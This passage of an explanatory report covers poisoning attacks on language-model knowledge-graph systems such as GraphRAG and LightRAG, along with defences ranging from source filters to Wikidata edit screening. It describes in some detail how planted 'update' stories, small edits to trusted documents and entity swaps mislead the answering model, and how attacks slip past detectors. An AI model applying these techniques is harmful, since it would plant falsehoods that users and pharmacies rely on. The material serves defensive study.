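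The note about the shared source had almost no effect on the small models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected or declined to judge every claim that came with it. The model responded in nearly the same way to a plain table listing each report's original source. But when the wording differed between reports, a similar note lowered its acceptance only to 0.36. None of the four models is among the strongest of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

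*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found a similar weakness with facts in tables, which are closer to the contents of a graph. All the models it tested favoured repeated information, even when the repetition came from no new source. Asking them to pay attention to credibility and repetition reduced the effect.

Such instructions work only if the information about sources is true. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even if nothing in the conversation verifies the claim. An insider who can edit provenance fields could therefore make five copies of one record look independent, unless the system uses something like signed provenance.

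A more reliable approach is to remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into 15,084 real news articles and showed phi4 only one report from each chain of copies. This reduced the share of false claims phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for copies that another language model had reworded. Phi4 still accepted 34% when the reworded copies also contained invented details. The filter also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and ten points for Llama 3.2.

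These filters depend on text. The first compares wording, and it caught 92% of lightly edited copies but none of 200 articles that phi4 had rewritten. The second checks whether a later report names any people or places that the earlier one doesn't. A triple has almost nothing for these filters to compare, because "Zelvat is made by Norvane" looks the same whether a supplier copied it or read it off the box.

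### What a merge loses with its provenance

A graph therefore needs a record of sources to show which records belong together, as wording can for news reports. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026), for example, groups records by source before a model reads them, but someone first has to specify which records belong together. Dong's detector needs every value labeled with its source because it compares each pair of sources across many questions.

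Many merges discard this information. A graph holds each triple only once, so merging the eight catalogues without provenance leaves two triples about Zelvat's maker, one for each firm. The table compares what the pharmacy could work out after three kinds of merge.

| What the merge keeps | What it contains about Zelvat's maker | What the pharmacy can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Triples only | Norvane; the false maker | Nothing about the support for either |
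| Triples and a count of sources | Norvane, 3; the false maker, 5 | The false maker leads by 16 to 1 |
| Every triple with its sources | Three named catalogues; five named catalogues | If the five share other rare mistakes, Norvane leads by 16 to 1 |

Keeping only the count is arguably the worst of the three, because the pharmacy becomes confident in the wrong answer and has no way to correct it. Some merges also settle conflicts by keeping only the most common value. The pharmacy would then have a single triple naming the false maker, with no sign that three suppliers had disagreed.

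Unless the pharmacy has kept the original catalogues, it cannot recover the suppliers' names. Without the names, it cannot find out how often any two suppliers made the same mistake. It also cannot tell whether the records came from five careful suppliers or from one bad supplier and four that copied it, because both cases produce the same graph.

Listing only the immediate source of each statement can also mislead. ROBOKOP takes in statements from the Gene Ontology, so anyone who merges the two may find two sources listed for a statement that one curator entered once.

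## What changes when software builds the graph from documents?

The merges described so far combine triples that people or import programs had already entered. Many newer systems instead have a language model build the graph from ordinary documents. Anyone who can add or edit one of those documents has some of a curator's power, even without permission to edit the graph itself.

### From a leaflet to an answer

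The best-known system of this kind is Microsoft's GraphRAG. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, describe its steps, which would work like this on the pharmacy's leaflets and supplier letters:

1. Software cuts the documents into short passages.
2. A language model lists the entities and relations in each passage. From "Norvane makes Zelvat. It is based in Denmark", it should extract (Zelvat, is made by, Norvane) and (Norvane, is based in, Denmark).
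3. Software merges the small graphs from all the passages, so that every mention of Norvane becomes one entity.
4. Software divides the merged graph into communities, which are groups of closely connected entities, and a language model writes a summary of each.
5. When someone asks a question, the system selects the relevant summaries and a language model answers from them.

LightRAG, an open-source alternative, keeps the original passages searchable alongside the graph and can answer from both. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, applied it to two volumes of official guidance on UK building rules. The software produced 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations, far more than a curator could easily check by hand.

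An attacker who works through documents has less control than one who writes directly to the database, because the language model selects the triples to extract. But the model also puts the attacker's claims into the correct format, so a format check will accept them. In *Structure Is Not Security*, a conference talk about graphs that store an agent's memory, Truta (2026) argues that checking the structure therefore gives false assurance. The merging in step 3 can also create false identity links.

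In a 2021 experiment that predates GraphRAG, researchers got invented threat reports into a cybersecurity knowledge graph. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI for investigating public sources and cyber threats. They list the poisoning of such knowledge graphs among the known risks, but found that researchers had tested the field's agents only under benign conditions.

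### Why planted passages often fail

PoisonedRAG is a standard attack on systems that retrieve plain text. Each planted passage begins with the target question, which makes the system likely to retrieve it, and continues with text supporting the attacker's answer.

In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why this works less well once software has turned the passage into a graph. A question such as "Who makes Zelvat?" contains no complete triple, so the part of the passage that helped retrieval mostly disappears. The rest may yield only one or two facts with weak links to the real ones. These facts tend to form a small, separate community, which the system ranks low. Hidden instructions work no better, because a command to ignore earlier instructions contains no entities or relations to extract.

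*KEPo* compares PoisonedRAG with two attacks designed for graphs: GRAGPoison, from *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), and the paper's own method, also called KEPo. The table gives the share of questions for which the system's answer supported the attacker's claim, averaged over three datasets. Global search ranks summaries of communities, while local search looks for individual entities and relations close to the question.

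| System | PoisonedRAG, five texts per question | GRAGPoison, one text | KEPo, one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text retrieval | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

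The graph clearly weakened PoisonedRAG here, but how much a graph protects depends heavily on the test. Wen and colleagues report that the same attack succeeded 70% of the time on GraphRAG. They built each graph from a single book or Wikipedia article, so a planted passage competed with much less genuine material.

### A false claim presented as news

KEPo avoids the isolation problem by attaching the false claim to a true one. The attacker can ask the system questions and publish text where the system will collect it, but cannot see the graph or the model.

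The attacker first asks who makes Zelvat and learns that Norvane does. A language model then writes a short history in which Norvane made Zelvat, doubts later arose about the arrangement, and a recent report names another firm as the maker. The text mentions Zelvat and Norvane in ordinary factual sentences, so the software links it to the genuine facts about them. Because the false claim has the latest date, the model that answers the question is likely to treat it as an update.

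Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason, based on how surprising a new text Y is after an existing text X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p is the probability a language model gives to Y, and |Y| is the length of Y in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. They argue that a gradual story fits better into the graph than a bare contradiction because it is less surprising per token. The derivation simply assumes that the invented transition is more predictable than the false claim.

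Their experiment is better evidence. Removing the invented steps before and after the true fact lowered KEPo's success rate against LightRAG's local search from 63.3% to 36.6% on questions about stories.

The rates in the table include questions that the system had already answered wrongly before the attack. KEPo's average success rate against GraphRAG with local search falls from 72.2% to 63.1% when those questions are excluded. The researchers also used a simplified version of GraphRAG. With global search, KEPo succeeded on only 10.3% of questions in one of the three datasets.

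The attack stayed effective when the team changed the model that wrote LightRAG's answers. With local search, it succeeded in 57% to 76% of cases across four models and three datasets. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both now well behind the strongest models, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

Three simple defences, including rewording the user's question and scanning for suspicious commands, lowered the attack's success rate by less than one percentage point. Rewording the question doesn't change the graph.

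### Changing a few words in a trusted document

Wen and colleagues studied an attacker who can edit existing documents but not add new ones. A Wikipedia editor or an employee who maintains the pharmacy's leaflets would fit this description.

Their targeted attack looks for a community in which a small edit will have a large effect. It gives each community that contains the target entity a score:

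V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L)

D measures how many links the entity has within the community, C measures how often it lies on the shortest paths between other entities, and L is the length of the community's summary. Zelvat would score highly in a community where it connects most of the other entities and the summary is short. The attacker then ranks the passages about Zelvat and its direct neighbours, and has a language model rewrite the top ones. The attack succeeded 55.8% of the time with one passage changed, 81.3% with two and 91.2% with three.

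The two papers disagree about the access this requires. Wen and colleagues write that the attacker has no access to the finished graph, whereas Chen and colleagues say the method needs full access to the database. Computing the score requires a graph, but an attacker who can read all the documents could build a similar one. That would be realistic for an insider, or if the graph is made from public pages, but much less so for an outsider if the files are private.

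| Text | Success | PoisonedRAG's success | Words changed, minimum | Words changed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 93.1% | 71.5% | 48 | 155 |
| Wikipedia on the 2007–2008 financial crisis | 89.5% | 68.9% | 76 | 325 |
| Wikipedia on Japan's asset price bubble | 91.2% | 70.8% | 113 | 334 |

The paper's headline claim combines the highest success rate with the smallest edit, 48 words or about 0.05% of the text. Average edits ranged from 0.16% to 0.81% of the text. Each text had only 20 to 30 questions, and a language model judged whether the attack had succeeded.

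In the general attack, the attacker has no specific target and tries to make the whole graph worse. The attack relies on step 2, where the model has to work out that "It" in "It is based in Denmark" means Norvane. If the attacker changes "It" to "The business", the software may create a separate entity called "The business" and link Denmark to that instead. The sentence still reads normally, but the graph would then have no link between Norvane and Denmark, so it couldn't be used to find the home country of Zelvat's maker.

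A language model proposes several such rewrites for each passage, and a formula picks one. The formula gives points for changing the extracted entities and relations. It is also supposed to favor rewrites close to the original meaning, but as printed it gives more points to less similar ones.

Changing 60 words in Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War cut GraphRAG's accuracy from 95% to 50%. LightRAG's fell from 90% to 45% under the same kind of attack. Replacing words with synonyms lowered each system's accuracy only to 85%, so the choice of words evidently mattered.

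The attack also left only 28% of the article's original relations in GraphRAG's graph. The edits may not have caused all of that loss, because a language model can extract different relations each time it processes the same text. The comparison doesn't include a second graph built from the unedited article, which would have shown how much of the loss came from this variation.

Wen and colleagues report that the edits make up less than 0.05% of the text, but this figure may be too low. They count 94,496 words in *The Little Prince*, which has fewer than 20,000 words in English, so their word totals look more like character counts. If so, the true share is several times larger, though still well below 1%.

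The team also tried existing detectors, including one that looks for unnatural wording and one that uses a language model to judge whether a passage is poisoned. The detectors found almost none of the altered passages. They read each passage separately, but much of the damage is in the missing connections between passages. A reviewer who compared the old and new versions of the document would see all 60 changed words, but might not understand why they mattered.

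### Swapping names

*LogicPoison* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) breaks connections by swapping entities of the same type. At the pharmacy, an attacker could swap Norvane with another company in some documents. The text would still name a company wherever a reader expects one, but the path from Zelvat to its maker's country would lead to the wrong place or stop.

The method swaps hub entities, which hold much of the graph together, and bridge entities, which are needed to answer a particular question. Xiao and colleagues report that the attack significantly reduced performance on several benchmarks and was more effective and harder to notice than earlier attacks. A sentence that names the wrong maker is false, so the method differs little from injecting false content, although they describe it as targeting reasoning instead.

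A few well-placed changes can also affect many questions. In *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026), an attack that changed 49 of the 311,419 structures in a HippoRAG 2 index succeeded 94% of the time, and each change affected six questions on average. In the same test, PoisonedRAG affected about one question for every three changes. On GraphRAG, the 2026 attack needed 300 to 450 changes, nearly 5% of a much smaller index. These figures are counts of index parts, so they can't be compared with the word counts for the other attacks.

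### Do shared relations beat planted passages?

GRAGPoison also tries to corrupt many answers with few changes. It looks for a relation that many questions depend on and plants a competing one. If customers ask about the country, address and safety record of Zelvat's maker, a false "is made by" relation could spoil all three answers.

The thesis by He compared this approach with PoisonedRAG on one LightRAG system, with the same scoring and five planted passages per question. The 150 questions asked about UK building rules, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value and none of the correct ones in at least two of three runs.

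The planted passages succeeded on 33 questions and the shared relations on 22, the opposite of what he had predicted before running the attacks. The difference doesn't show that planted passages work better, because the thesis made seven main tests and the result doesn't meet the stricter standard that this requires. But it also doesn't support the claim that the graph is the easier target.

The comparison also left out two of GRAGPoison's advantages. To keep the two attacks comparable, He's version omitted the claim that the false relation is more recent, which is the most effective part of the original attack according to the thesis. A fixed number of passages per question removes most of the benefit of attacking many questions at once.

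Chen and colleagues found the opposite ranking on LightRAG, where GRAGPoison worked better with one text than PoisonedRAG did with five. LightRAG's settings may explain part of this. He used a mode that gives the model original passages as well as facts from the graph, so a planted passage could reach the model as plain text. In a separate run without the graph, PoisonedRAG still cut accuracy on the targeted questions from 92% to 71%.

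A smaller test in the thesis supports KEPo's central idea. He planted invented notices of a 2026 amendment for three rules and asked about each rule six times. All 18 answers repeated the false value and presented it as current. Most also gave the correct value, but as the old rule, so none of the 18 counted as a successful attack under the strict scoring. Someone designing a staircase from such an answer would still use the wrong width.

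### How planted facts got past a source filter

He also tested the shared-relation attack against a filter that favours passages from a list of approved documents. The filter reduced the attack's success rate from 15.7% to 2.3% and raised accuracy on the attacked questions from 42% to 86%. None of the planted passages reached the model.

Some planted claims still reached the model after filtering. LightRAG stores a short description of each entity and relation, which it merges from every document that mentions them, without recording which document contributed what. The filter removed passages but left these descriptions unchanged. For two attacked questions, He inspected everything the model received, three times each, and found the false claim in the descriptions every time.

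The same thing happened with a genuine amendment that He left off the approved list. The system answered 17 of 20 questions about it correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was on the list and 3 when it was absent altogether. The filter therefore did not stop unapproved information, true or false, from entering the graph. Checking documents before the software extracts anything would close this gap, but it would not stop an insider who can add documents to the approved list.

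Another of He's defences compared the graph's numbers with a table of official values. It had no measurable effect, partly because the attack misstated where a rule applied without changing the number.

A third defence checked each sentence of the answer against its cited sources and withheld the answer if the sources didn't clearly support it. Together with the source filter, it reduced the attack's success to zero, but the system answered only 19% of the attacked questions correctly because it refused 77% of them. Accuracy on the other questions fell from 90% to 32%.

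### Checking one step at a time

*Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) describes HoG-GRAG, a defence that works between retrieval and answering. It splits a question into ordered steps, such as "Who makes Zelvat?" followed by "Where is that company based?". It looks for inconsistencies at each step, removes entities and relations that appear compromised, and adds only the minimum of missing evidence. The paper reports that HoG-GRAG recovers "a large fraction of the lost performance" on several datasets and versions of GraphRAG.

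The method repairs only the part of the graph retrieved for one question. Unless someone also corrects the stored graph, the software has to find the false relation again for the next question. Splitting and checking each question must also take more computing time than a single retrieval. A one-step question such as "Who makes Zelvat?" has no chain to compare, so the method probably helps less with simple facts.

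An attacker who knows about the check could try to evade it by giving the false maker its own plausible address and history in the graph. The path from Zelvat to a country would then contain no obvious inconsistency.

He's thesis notes that researchers usually test defences against attackers who don't adapt, so it tests three attacks, each designed to evade one of its own defences. None gained anything against the full set of defences, but the source filter had already removed every planted passage, so the experiment couldn't show whether the other defences would have held. The thesis also didn't test a patient attacker, who would revise the text after seeing how a defence responded.

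## Which defences work against someone with legitimate access?

An insider who can approve documents can get past a source filter like He's. Most defences are similarly weak against curators, who need some power to change the graph to do their job. The graph's owner can still limit how much one account can change and make bad changes easier to find and undo.

The table lists the main defences in roughly the order in which a false statement meets them, with the grounds for trusting each.

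| Defence | Grounds for trusting it |
|---|---|
| Separate editing rights, second approver | Common practice and engineering judgement |
| Read-only access for agents | Follows from how the permission works |
| Automatic screening of edits | Tests on past Wikidata edits, but not on attackers trying to evade it |
| Validation rules | Engineering judgement |
| Signatures and hashes | Sound cryptography; engineering judgement about their use against poisoning |
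| List of approved sources | One test with planted passages, which left a gap |
| Discounting copied sources | Tests with simulated falsifiers, some of whom succeeded |
| Coherence and conservativity tests | Tests on honest mistakes |
| Pinned versions, delayed release, withdrawal of sources | Engineering judgement |

### Who may change what

The batch-number axiom caused 40,000 supplements to be classified as medicines, while a false triple about Zelvat's maker affects one product. It therefore makes sense to let fewer people change axioms, mappings and identity links than change facts. At the pharmacy, product curators could edit records, an ontology editor could write axioms, and a third person could approve mappings to suppliers.

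Some curated graphs already separate proposing a term from approving it. *Annotation of phenotypic diversity* describes Phenex, a program that curators use to record the physical traits of species. A curator who finds a term missing from the ontology sends a request with a suggested name, parent class and definition, and the ontology's community decides whether to add it. Meanwhile, the curator can keep working with a temporary identifier, but the data may then refer to a term that nobody has checked. A system that loaded such terms with their suggested parent classes would load unreviewed axioms.

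OpenStreetMap's wiki keeps its own structured data items and has had a separate role for some changes to them since 2018. According to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Data administrators*, people in this role can merge two items, redirect one to another, and create new relations. Merging two items has much the same effect as an identity link, so it makes sense to restrict it to a separate role.

Other software leaves the decision to whoever installs it. Semantic MediaWiki's *Create protection* describes a setting that lets only certain users create new relations, but the setting is off by default. Even when it is on, it doesn't restrict the use of approved relations, so an insider can still name a false maker for Zelvat with the existing relation "is made by".

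Dividing rights among roles limits an insider, or an attacker who has taken over a curator's account, to the damage that one role can do. It does little against a compromised supplier, who needs no rights in the pharmacy's graph.

### A second approver

Many biomedical ontologies and databases use GitHub, a site for managing software code, where an editor proposes a change and somebody else merges it. *WikiPathways 2024* describes this process for a database of biological pathways. Anyone with a free GitHub account can propose a new or changed pathway. Automated tests then check the proposal, and human reviewers concentrate on questions that need biological knowledge.

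The tests also allow the database to merge minor edits automatically. This saves time, but a small edit can have a large effect. For example, changing one word moves Zelvat from Supplement to Medicine. Maintainers who let minor edits merge without human review should therefore define "minor" by what a change affects, including what the reasoner infers from it, rather than by how many words it alters.

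A second approver helps most against a compromised curator account, because the attacker would have to take over another account or deceive its owner. It helps less against an insider, who may know which colleague approves edits without reading them. The two accounts must also belong to different people, which is hard to ensure on an open site. The network of 26 false accounts reported on Wikipedia could have approved one another's edits.

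The person who approves an edit should check it against a source that the editor didn't provide. If two reviewers each independently missed 30% of false edits, both would miss only 9%. But if both checked Zelvat's maker against a data sheet that the insider had doctored, they would probably make the same mistake, and the second review would add almost nothing. The Cell Ontology, a vocabulary of cell types, asks people who request a new term for references and for their ORCID, an identifier for researchers, according to *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics*, but the references help only if the reviewer reads them.

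One approval of a supplier's update may cover thousands of lines. No reviewer can check them all, so the pharmacy has to rely more on the automatic comparisons described later.

### Agents that can only propose

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommended read-only access for agents that answer questions. An agent whose job is to edit the graph should be able to prepare a change but not publish it.

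Ontobot, an automated agent described in *A Change Language for Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*, watches an ontology's GitHub tickets for a set phrase followed by a list of requested changes. It edits a copy of the ontology and submits the result as a proposal for the ontology's maintainers to review and merge. Ontobot makes the requested changes whether or not they are correct, so the maintainers' review is the only protection. If the proposal appears under the agent's name, the maintainers also need to check who wrote the ticket.

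Permissions for agents can be wider than they appear. A database run by the HHEAR Data Center lists the right to create relations separately, but also bundles it with the right to create and edit pages. The site runs on MediaWiki, which lets users grant such bundles to agents, meaning programs that act on their behalf. An agent never gets more rights than its user has, but a user who can create relations and wants an agent only to write pages might give it both rights without noticing.

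### How Wikidata screens edits

Wikidata publishes edits immediately and relies on volunteers to undo the bad ones. In 2017, a vandal changed its entry for Bulgaria, and iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got the answer "Despacito", a pop song. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, mention this case as a reason for better screening and describe a detector called Graph2Text. It rates an edit in four steps:

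1. Software compares the item before and after the edit and lists what the editor inserted, removed or changed.
2. It converts each change to text, replacing Wikidata's identifiers with English names and adding a prefix for the type of change. A new maker for Zelvat would become something like "change: Zelvat, manufacturer, Norvane" followed by the new name.
3. A small multilingual language model rates each change, and the software averages the ratings.
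4. A second model combines the average with information about the edit and the editor, such as the age of the account, its user groups, and whether the editor is anonymous. It then gives the probability that somebody will revert the edit.

Converting edits to text lets one model handle both triples and descriptions in many languages. Older detectors needed separate hand-made features for each kind of edit.

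The training data came from 4.8 million edits that people made through Wikidata's web interface between September 2021 and September 2023. An edit counted as bad if somebody had reverted it. The team left out edits that people made and then reverted themselves, and edits from disputes in which editors kept reverting each other. These two groups made up 57.7% of all reverted edits, so a revert is only a rough sign of vandalism.

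The team held back the last three months of edits for testing. It compared Graph2Text with ORES, the older detector then in use, and with two partial versions of its own system. In the table, AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad edit as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. The other columns show how many edits volunteers would have to read to find a given share of the bad ones.

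| Detector | AUC | To find 99% | To find 90% | To find 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORES | 0.859 | 55% | 12% | 6% |
| Editor and edit details only | 0.880 | 45% | 11% | 6% |
| Content only | 0.876 | 40% | 18% | 7% |
| Graph2Text | 0.924 | 29% | 9% | 4% |

Graph2Text saves volunteers the most work when they want to find nearly every bad edit. If finding 90% of bad edits is enough, it reduces the share of edits they must read only from 12% to 9%.

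Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli (2017), in *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata*, reported that their detector, which became part of ORES, caught 89% of vandalism while cutting the workload by 98%. The 2025 result for ORES is much weaker, but the two tests used different data. Trokhymovych and colleagues kept every reverted edit and only a sample of the others, so bad edits were unusually common in their test data.

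### From the paper to the live service

Graph2Text went into production in November 2025 at the request of Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid data service. According to *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*, an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public task tracker, the first version for the live service performed worse than the one in the paper, with an AUC of 0.899 instead of 0.934 on edits labelled by an expert. The code had left out the name of the edited item and treated anonymous editors as if their accounts were zero days old. The researchers found these mistakes by rerunning the paper's test, and the corrected version matched the original. Without that test, the service could have gone live with a weaker detector and no visible sign of the problem in its output.

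Since July 2026, the Foundation has also published the scores in a public live stream. Before the stream opened, the service typically took about 0.4 seconds to score an edit, and the slowest 1% of requests took more than 2.5 seconds, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*. Delays grew when the stream went live, so the engineers added capacity in August.

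Companies that copy Wikidata can use the revert-risk score to hold back suspicious changes, though it doesn't stop an edit from appearing. Wikimedia Enterprise planned to attach the score to each item in its data feed. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata* specifies that the score is optional, so if the scoring service fails, the item goes out without one. A cautious customer would have to wait when the score is missing.

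### Ten edits a second

Trokhymovych and colleagues put Wikidata's traffic at around 10 edits a second, or 864,000 a day. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, volunteers would get about 8,600 false alarms a day. At one minute each, checking them would take 18 people a full eight-hour day. Traffic may now be lower. Wikimedia Foundation engineers counted about five edits a second in a five-minute sample from 2026, which would halve the false alarms.

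Volunteers can also review fewer edits by trusting some editors. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Consider injecting only non-autopatrolled edits of Wikidata to recent changes* reports that Wikidata automatically marks 97.3% of edits as checked because they come from bots, administrators or trusted community members. At 10 edits a second, that leaves about 23,000 edits a day from everyone else, and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 230 false alarms. A group of volunteers could handle that many, but they would skip every edit by a trusted curator.

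The same entry proposes that Wikipedia's lists of recent changes show only the remaining 2.7% of Wikidata edits. Its author wants to reduce server load and make vandalism easier to see. These are good reasons, though a commenter objected that people also use the lists for other purposes. The proposal was still open in mid-2026. If the Foundation adopts it, fewer people will happen to see an insider's edit.

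If trusted editors are flagged more often, people will probably start to ignore the warnings. After a change to the ORES thresholds in 2017, a user complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that half their watchlist was red, meaning "very likely damaging", although the edits came from trusted users.

### Would the detector notice a trusted editor's lie?

Graph2Text estimates the chance that somebody will revert an edit, which isn't the same as the chance that the edit is false. Leaving aside mistaken reverts,

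P(reverted) = P(false) × P(somebody notices, if it is false)

Suppose 2% of edits that replace one plausible manufacturer with another are false, and other editors notice and revert one in twenty of those false edits. That is 0.1% of all these replacements, and the training data labels the rest as good. Even a model that learns perfectly from this data will rate a plausible false edit as safe.

The expert test has a similar gap. An experienced editor judged 1,000 edits as ones to keep, to revert, or "not sure", and the team left out the uncertain ones, leaving 755. A careful lie would probably be among the roughly one-quarter of edits the expert couldn't judge, and the test doesn't measure how the detector handles those.

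Using information about editors to detect vandalism makes an insider even harder to catch. *Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2016) studied 24 million edits from Wikidata's first two years and found that vandalism made up 12.42% of edits by unregistered users but only 0.07% of edits by registered ones. Suppose an edit's content is ten times as common in vandalism as in good edits. If the only other information is whether the editor has an account, the probability of vandalism is 59% for an unregistered editor and 0.7% for a registered one, so the same content would attract attention only if it came from the unregistered editor.

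In that study, the number of edits an account had made was by itself a better guide than all the information about the statement. It reached an AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.807 for measures of how common the relation and value were. Checking for values that were unusual for a particular relation didn't improve the detector. Wikidata was young and sparsely connected at the time, so this check might work better now.

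An insider can also make changes that the text model doesn't receive. Wikidata lets editors rank a statement as preferred, normal or deprecated, and deprecated is for statements that are wrong or out of date. Graph2Text does not yet process changes of rank. A curator could deprecate the statement that names Zelvat's true maker, and software that ignores deprecated statements would stop returning it, although the triple had not changed.

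The detector's code, data and trained model are public. Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use them to design edits that avoid detection, but they don't report testing this. An attacker would not need many attempts if the detector already rated the account as trustworthy.

The content-only version could run alongside the full one, so that a volunteer can review edits that look risky by their content but get a low score because of who made them. This would produce more false alarms because the content-only version is less accurate, though earlier work suggests that the loss of accuracy can be modest. Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2019) found that an older detector gave harmless edits by new and anonymous users much higher vandalism scores than harmless edits by established users. The researchers reduced the ratio between the two groups' scores from 310.7 to 11.9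 and still reached an AUC of 0.963. They wanted to be fairer to newcomers, but a detector of this kind should also lower an edit's score less when it comes from an established account.

Even a content-only detector would probably miss a subtle falsehood about Zelvat's maker. It could do better against crude edits made through a compromised curator. It is largely untested against a compromised supplier, because the training data excluded bot edits and suppliers' data usually arrives through import programs.

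### What validation rules can catch

A validation rule describes the form that correct data must have. SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is a W3C standard for writing such rules for graphs. Suppose the pharmacy has four:

- Every Product has exactly one maker.
- Every maker is a Company.
- Every batch number is a letter followed by two digits.
- No Product is both a Supplement and a Medicine.

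An OWL reasoner treats a missing fact as unknown, but a SHACL check can report it as an error. The first rule therefore catches deletions as well as additions. The table shows how the four rules handle different edits.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Name B17 as Zelvat's maker | Rejected, because B17 is not a Company |
| Delete Zelvat's maker | Rejected, because Zelvat has no maker |
| Add the false maker beside Norvane | Rejected, because Zelvat has two makers |
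| Replace Norvane with the false maker | Accepted |
| Change Zelvat from a Supplement to a Medicine | Accepted |
| Change batch number B17 to B71 | Accepted |

The third result matters because many of the published attacks only add triples. Limiting the home country relation to one value would have blocked an attack like the one that gave Norvane a second home country. To get around this limit, the attacker would also have to remove the true triple, which an outsider may not have permission to do. But an insider who can change a record can replace the value in one edit. The pharmacy also can't limit every relation to one value, since a product may have several ingredients or sellers.

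The order of the checks matters too. If the pharmacy validates its data only before the reasoner runs, the batch-number axiom passes, because no record yet lists a Supplement as a Medicine. If it also validates the inferred facts, the fourth rule rejects all 40,000 supplements. An insider could get around this by weakening the fourth rule first, so the person who edits the ontology should not also be able to edit the validation rules.

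Validation limits all three kinds of attacker to false statements with the right form, which are also the ones an AI system is most likely to accept as true. Stricter rules can still help if they include outside knowledge, such as an official list of the firms licensed to make each product. The pharmacy is then comparing two sources, and the benefit depends on who controls the second.

### What a signature proves

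An owner can record where statements came from by placing them in named graphs. A named graph is a set of triples with its own identifier, so other statements can describe the whole set. The pharmacy could store the wholesaler's September catalogue in one named graph and record who supplied it, when it arrived, and who approved it. The October catalogue could go in another.

A digital signature protects that record against forgery. The signer uses a secret key to calculate a code from the statement, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes "Norvane" to another name, the check fails. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a whole dataset without a key, and it changes if any triple changes. Since the triples in a graph have no fixed order, the software must first arrange them in a standard way, or two copies of the same graph could have different hashes.

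A hash of the complete catalogue also reveals deletions, which signatures on individual statements do not. If an insider deletes "Zelvat is made by Norvane", every remaining signature is still valid, but the catalogue's hash no longer matches. The mismatch shows only that something has changed, so the pharmacy needs an earlier copy to find out what.

An insider can sign a false statement with a genuine key, and the signature will be valid because it only proves who made the statement. Signatures help once someone, such as a pharmacy, discovers the lie and can then find everything else signed with the same key.

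Signatures offer less protection against a compromised curator. If the key is stored on the curator's computer, an attacker who controls the computer can probably use it. A separate device that requires the curator to press a button for each signature makes this harder, but a curator who signs hundreds of edits a day may not read each one.

Whether a digital signature protects against a compromised supplier depends on where the attacker got in. An attacker who alters the catalogue on the supplier's download server can't produce a valid signature without the key, but one who changes the supplier's database before the catalogue is signed gets a valid signature on false data. A hash published on the same server as the catalogue offers little protection, since the attacker can replace both.

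Signatures could also help with copied records. If four suppliers kept the original signature when they copied a fifth supplier's statement about Zelvat's maker, the pharmacy's software could count the five statements as one source. But a supplier who wants to look independent can replace the original signature with its own, so the pharmacy would still need to look for shared mistakes.

### Reviewing what an update changes

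The pharmacy can pin a version of a supplier's ontology instead of reading it live. Pinning means using one fixed release, identified by its hash, until somebody approves the next. The supplier's new axiom would then have no effect until the pharmacy had tested the update.

The reviewer should look at what the reasoner infers as well as at the edited lines. If Cl stands for everything a reasoner derives from a graph, including the original statements, the reviewer needs two lists:

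added = Cl(new graph) − Cl(old graph)
removed = Cl(old graph) − Cl(new graph)

The batch-number axiom appears as one harmless-looking addition in a list of edited lines, but it adds 80,000 entries to the list of inferred changes, because each of the 40,000 supplements becomes a Medicine and therefore a Restricted Product. That is too many to read by hand, but software can group the entries by cause and report that one new axiom has reclassified 40,000 products as medicines. Unlike the conservativity test, this comparison covers individual products as well as classes.

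The pharmacy could also hold any release that changes the size of an important class by more than, say, 1%. An insider who knows the limit can stay under it by writing a narrower axiom that affects only 30 fish oils. The limit works better against a supplier, who may not know what it is, what other axioms the pharmacy has or which classes it watches. For the few classes that determine whether a product is safe to sell, a person should probably review every change, however small.

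### How long to wait

A delay before release gives other people time to find a false statement, and past cases suggest how long it might need to be. An hour would have kept out Sam Altman's false death date. Keeping out the "Nazism" label would probably have required a delay of about a week, and the false Seigenthaler biography four months, which is longer than most companies could wait.

Waiting to publish copied data helps only if the copier checks the source again first. Mapbox published a false name for New York weeks after OpenStreetMap had corrected it. Before each release, the pharmacy should therefore compare the waiting version with the supplier's current one and investigate anything the supplier has since changed back.

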